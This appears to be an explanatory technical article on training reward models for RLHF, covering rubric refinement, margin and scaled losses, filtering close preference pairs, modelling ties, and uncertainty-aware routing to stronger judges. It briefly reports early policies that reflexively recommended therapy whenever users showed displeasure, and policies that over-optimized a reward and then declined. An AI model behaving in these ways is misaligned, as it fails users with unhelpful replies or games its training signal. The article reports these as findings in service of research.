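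Even a large dataset can lack excellent responses if annotators are looking for bad ones. When Anthropic collected harmlessness data, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response, so the policy could learn what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead.

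### Rubrics refined on excellent responses

Developers can also borrow excellent responses from stronger models, but a reward model may then learn to recognize those models' style instead of their quality. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 borrowed responses to the training data didn't make an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model a better guide for the policy. They turned to rubrics because a list of yes-or-no criteria can leave style out. Their procedure has five steps:

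1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and writes a first rubric.
2. Stronger language models write a pool of candidate responses.
3. The researchers score all the candidates with the current rubric and take the top two.
4. GPT-4.1 looks for differences between these two and adds or sharpens criteria to reflect them.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with the new rubric.

For example, GPT-4.1 compared the two answers about a blood clot behind the eye that tied earlier at 18 out of 20. It then added a criterion requiring the response to mention the need for an urgent scan, and only one answer meets it.

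"Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the "diverse" version, several excellent models supplied 16 responses to each prompt. The win rate shows how often a policy trained on health questions with each rubric beat Qwen3-8B. HealthBench is a medical test with criteria written by experts.

| Rubric | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs | Health win rate | HealthBench score |
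|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Refinement raised accuracy by up to 9 points on strong pairs and by less than 4 on weak ones. Ties count as errors here, so much of the gain on strong pairs may come from breaking ties, as the procedure is meant to do. The rubric that was most accurate on strong pairs didn't produce the best policy, but a difference of 1.3 points on 1,000 pairs could be chance.

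The main weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4.1 wrote and refined the rubrics, chose the better response in each test pair and judged the final policies, while a smaller model from the same family checked the criteria. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that differences between two judges' preferences wouldn't affect the results, but it means the win rates show how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences, not people's. The HealthBench scores are a partly separate check, and they also rose, by about 17%.

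Some of the benefit came from having excellent responses to learn from. Training the policy to imitate two Gemini 2.5 Pro responses per prompt gave a health win rate of 25.8%, higher than the first rubric's. On one set of general prompts, imitation reached 35.9%, compared with 39.7% for the best rubric.

Diverse refinement also delayed over-optimization. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the first rubric or a single-pair refinement peaked early and then declined quickly. Those trained with the diverse refinement maintained their performance much longer before declining.

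A rubric can only separate responses by differences that can be put as yes-or-no questions. A criterion for a missing scan is easy to write, but it would be harder to write one for which of two condolence letters is warmer.

### Using the strength of a preference

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training treats "slightly better" and "significantly better" as the same label. Meta's Llama 2 team instead required a larger score gap for stronger preferences by adding a margin, m, to the loss:

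loss = log(1 + exp(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − m)))

The larger of two versions set m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the closest pairs. A gap of 3 on a "significantly better" pair then has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.05, so training keeps widening the gap. The table shows the effect on the helpfulness model's accuracy.

| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
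|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margin helped most on pairs where one response was clearly better. It didn't help on the closest pairs, because their margin m is zero and the loss doesn't change. It also pushed scores towards two extremes, which makes the gaps between scores less reliable as probabilities.

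In Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference project, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, much like showing the model pairs with stronger preferences more often. This "scaled" loss reached 83.5% on RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary loss and 78.5% for a loss with a margin. These differences could be due to chance because there are only 456 pairs, and few of them compare two strong responses.

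Both methods require someone to choose the numbers, but the reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns them from the data. It divides the range of score gaps into bands, one for each rating, with a middle band for "roughly equal". Training adjusts the boundaries along with the scores. This led to about a third fewer errors on the original RewardBench than ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and the remaining errors had much smaller score gaps.

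That comparison used a single base model, and the method's advantage over other methods that use strength is less consistent. Across three base models and two training datasets, its main version beat all three older methods in three of six comparisons on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. Most pairs in those benchmarks contain a wrong or flawed response, so the gains may not carry over to pairs of two good responses.

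The method is better than older methods at predicting how strong a preference is. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the rating to within one step 72.5% of the time. Among reward models trained with the older methods and given bands after training, the best did so 48.7% of the time.

Learned boundaries may also help when annotators use the scale differently. Moving every training label by one step barely changed accuracy on RewardBench, because the boundaries moved too. This should help when a company's annotators all say "better" where others would say "slightly better". It would help less if a dataset mixed the two groups, since one set of boundaries can't fit both.

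### Should close pairs stay in the training data?

OpenAI's summarization team found that its annotators' low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping annotators who often disagreed with others didn't help either.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained a reward model on all of their data from Anthropic's public dataset, then trained a new one on only the pairs with the largest score gaps. They trained policies with each reward model and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. The table shows the win rates, with the best result among the amounts of data they tried.

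| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share of pairs kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Picking the best of several results slightly overstates the filter's benefit, but the random subsets had the same advantage. More surprisingly, the new reward models were hardly more accurate than the old ones on test pairs. They did give the chosen response a higher probability, which means that their score gaps were larger. Razin and colleagues showed that more widely spread scores can speed up a policy's training even if the ranking is no better. That could explain much of the improvement, though Lin and colleagues didn't test it.

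In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) sorted pairs from OpenAI's summary comparisons by how much people agreed. Some pairs have many votes. In one, 22 people split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a question about a road trip. In another, all 22 chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample.

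The reward model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 random test pairs, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was the least accurate. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The model trained on the spread had the highest rank correlation with the ratings for coherence (0.54, against 0.35 for the high-agreement set) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51), but the high-agreement set did far better on factual consistency (0.75 against 0.35). Gooding and Mansoor warn that a model trained on high-agreement pairs can learn superficial features.

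The amount of information in each label helps reconcile these findings. If 95% of people prefer one response, a single person's choice carries about 0.71 bits of information about which response is more popular, where 1 bit would settle the matter. If 60% prefer it, the choice carries only about 0.03 bits. Pairs with such uninformative labels are a poor choice for a developer who can train on only 2,000 pairs, but OpenAI had already paid for its labels, so using even these was better than discarding them. A reward model learns nothing new from an obvious pair that it already ranks correctly. Training on a mixture of easy and hard pairs avoids both problems.

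The policies in Lin and colleagues' tests were also at an early stage. Before RLHF, they won only 44% to 53% of comparisons with responses from 2022. At that stage, a policy can improve a lot by learning to avoid poor responses, and clear pairs are good training data for that. None of the three studies tested accuracy specifically on pairs of strong responses, where losing close pairs should matter most.

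Filtering by score gap removes the pairs from which a reward model could learn finer distinctions. The averages that Lin and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B imply that the discarded 40% of pairs had a mean gap of about 0.37, which corresponds to a 59% predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Some of those pairs were real ties. Others probably differed in ways the first reward model missed, as with the urgent scan, and the filter can't distinguish these from ties. Lin and colleagues also found that policies got worse when they kept too few pairs, and suggest that the reward model had learned a simplified version of people's preferences.

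Close pairs would be more useful if more people labeled them. If the annotators mostly agree, the pair contains a subtle difference worth learning, and if they split evenly, it is a tie. To free up annotators' time for these difficult pairs, Gooding and Mansoor suggest generating and labeling the obvious ones automatically.

### Training with ties

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Statisticians extended it decades ago, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two versions. The simpler one requires a response to win by more before it counts as better:

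P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + k × exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The formula for B is the same with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If k is 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary one. Here are the predictions when k is 5.

| Score gap, A minus B | A better | Tie | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 66% | 14% |
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| 3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |

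When a pair is labelled as a tie, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so training pulls them together, whereas a forced choice would push them apart. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses this approach, with k set to 5, to train reward models for video generation. It reports that ordinary training often leaves sizeable gaps between the scores of tied videos, while training with ties brings those gaps close to zero and keeps the gaps large when one video is clearly better.

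For text, the main obstacle is a shortage of preference data in which people have marked ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found benefits in its experiments but had no such data. Many projects discard ties or don't let annotators report them. Nvidia left an "equally good" option out of HelpSteer2-Preference because it wanted annotators to look harder for small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

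Nvidia left 22% of the pairs in its data out of training because their three closest ratings averaged about zero. These pairs likely include ties and could serve as tie labels. But three ratings are only a rough guide, since three people choosing at random between two responses would all agree a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating an even split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 97 annotations of a single pair.

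A language-model judge that is offered a tie option may not use it well. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on formal preference questions that couldn't be answered from the information provided. The models often answered anyway, relying on arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order. An explicit "uncertain" option solved the problem in only some settings.

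### When the reward model is unsure

Uncertainty estimates are meant to show whether a small score gap reflects a real tie or the reward model can't reliably tell which response is better. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods, most of which give each response a range of plausible scores. If the ranges for two responses overlap, the comparison is treated as uncertain. One common way to get a range is to train several small scoring layers on the same language model and measure how much their scores differ. The choice of method mattered less than the size of the language model and whether it had already been tuned for reward modelling.

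Score ranges for individual responses can be misleading because scores have no fixed zero. Suppose one reward model scores two responses at 6.1 and 5.1, and another scores them at 2.1 and 1.1. The gap is 1 for both models, but each response's score differs by 4 between the models, so the ranges overlap and the comparison looks uncertain. One method in *RewardUQ* reduces this problem by penalizing pairs of scores that drift away from zero.

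Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, train a model that reads both responses and directly estimates the difference in quality between them. The model also measures how far the pair is from anything in its training data. If the pair is familiar, the model's estimate is used. If it is unfamiliar, a slower and stronger language model judges the pair and may call a tie.

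This method distinguishes a lack of training data from disagreement between people. A strong judge can help only with a lack of training data, so Xu and colleagues send it only the pairs that are unfamiliar to the reward model. If the reward model had seen enough recipes, it would still judge two excellent recipes for boiling an egg itself, even if it predicted a 50–50 split between them.

Accuracy fell as estimated uncertainty rose on both RewardBench and *RM-Bench*, and sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge raised accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. Policies trained with this routing also did better. The potential gain is large on some pairs, since DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, scored 78.9% on *RM-Bench*'s hard pairs, compared with 46.6% for a leading reward model. However, one response in each of those pairs is wrong, and a judge helps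 less when both are right.

Uncertainty estimates are not yet dependable enough to use without testing them on the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compared existing methods by their errors on the half of the data where each was most confident. Most did better than choosing half the data at random, but the results were inconsistent across datasets. The paper's own method did best on all three datasets.

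### Choosing from a set of equals

A reward model that can recognize ties can return a set of good responses instead of a single winner. A developer could include every response that scores within a certain distance of the highest, then choose among them at random or by another criterion, such as length or cost. The table extends the arithmetic from the best-of-N section to show how much quality this would sacrifice.

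| True gap | Average loss, following the reward model | Average loss, choosing at random | Cost of treating the pair as a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.50 | 1.36 |

At a gap of 0.2, the reward model's choice is barely better than a coin toss, so the developer can pick the shorter or cheaper response while giving up almost no quality. At a gap of 1, treating the pair as a tie nearly doubles the loss. The set of responses treated as tied should therefore be narrow. Each response's gap should also be measured from the top score, not from the next response's score, because a chain of small gaps can connect an excellent response to a mediocre one.

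During training, GRPO makes no update if every response in a group gets exactly the same reward, so a small bias towards length or formatting can't influence the policy on that prompt. Breaking ties by a fixed rule would reintroduce bias. For instance, always rewarding the shortest of several good responses would train the policy to write shorter ones whether or not users wanted them.

A set of equals does not protect against a bad response that the reward model greatly overrates, because a response that scores far above the rest will be the only member of the set.
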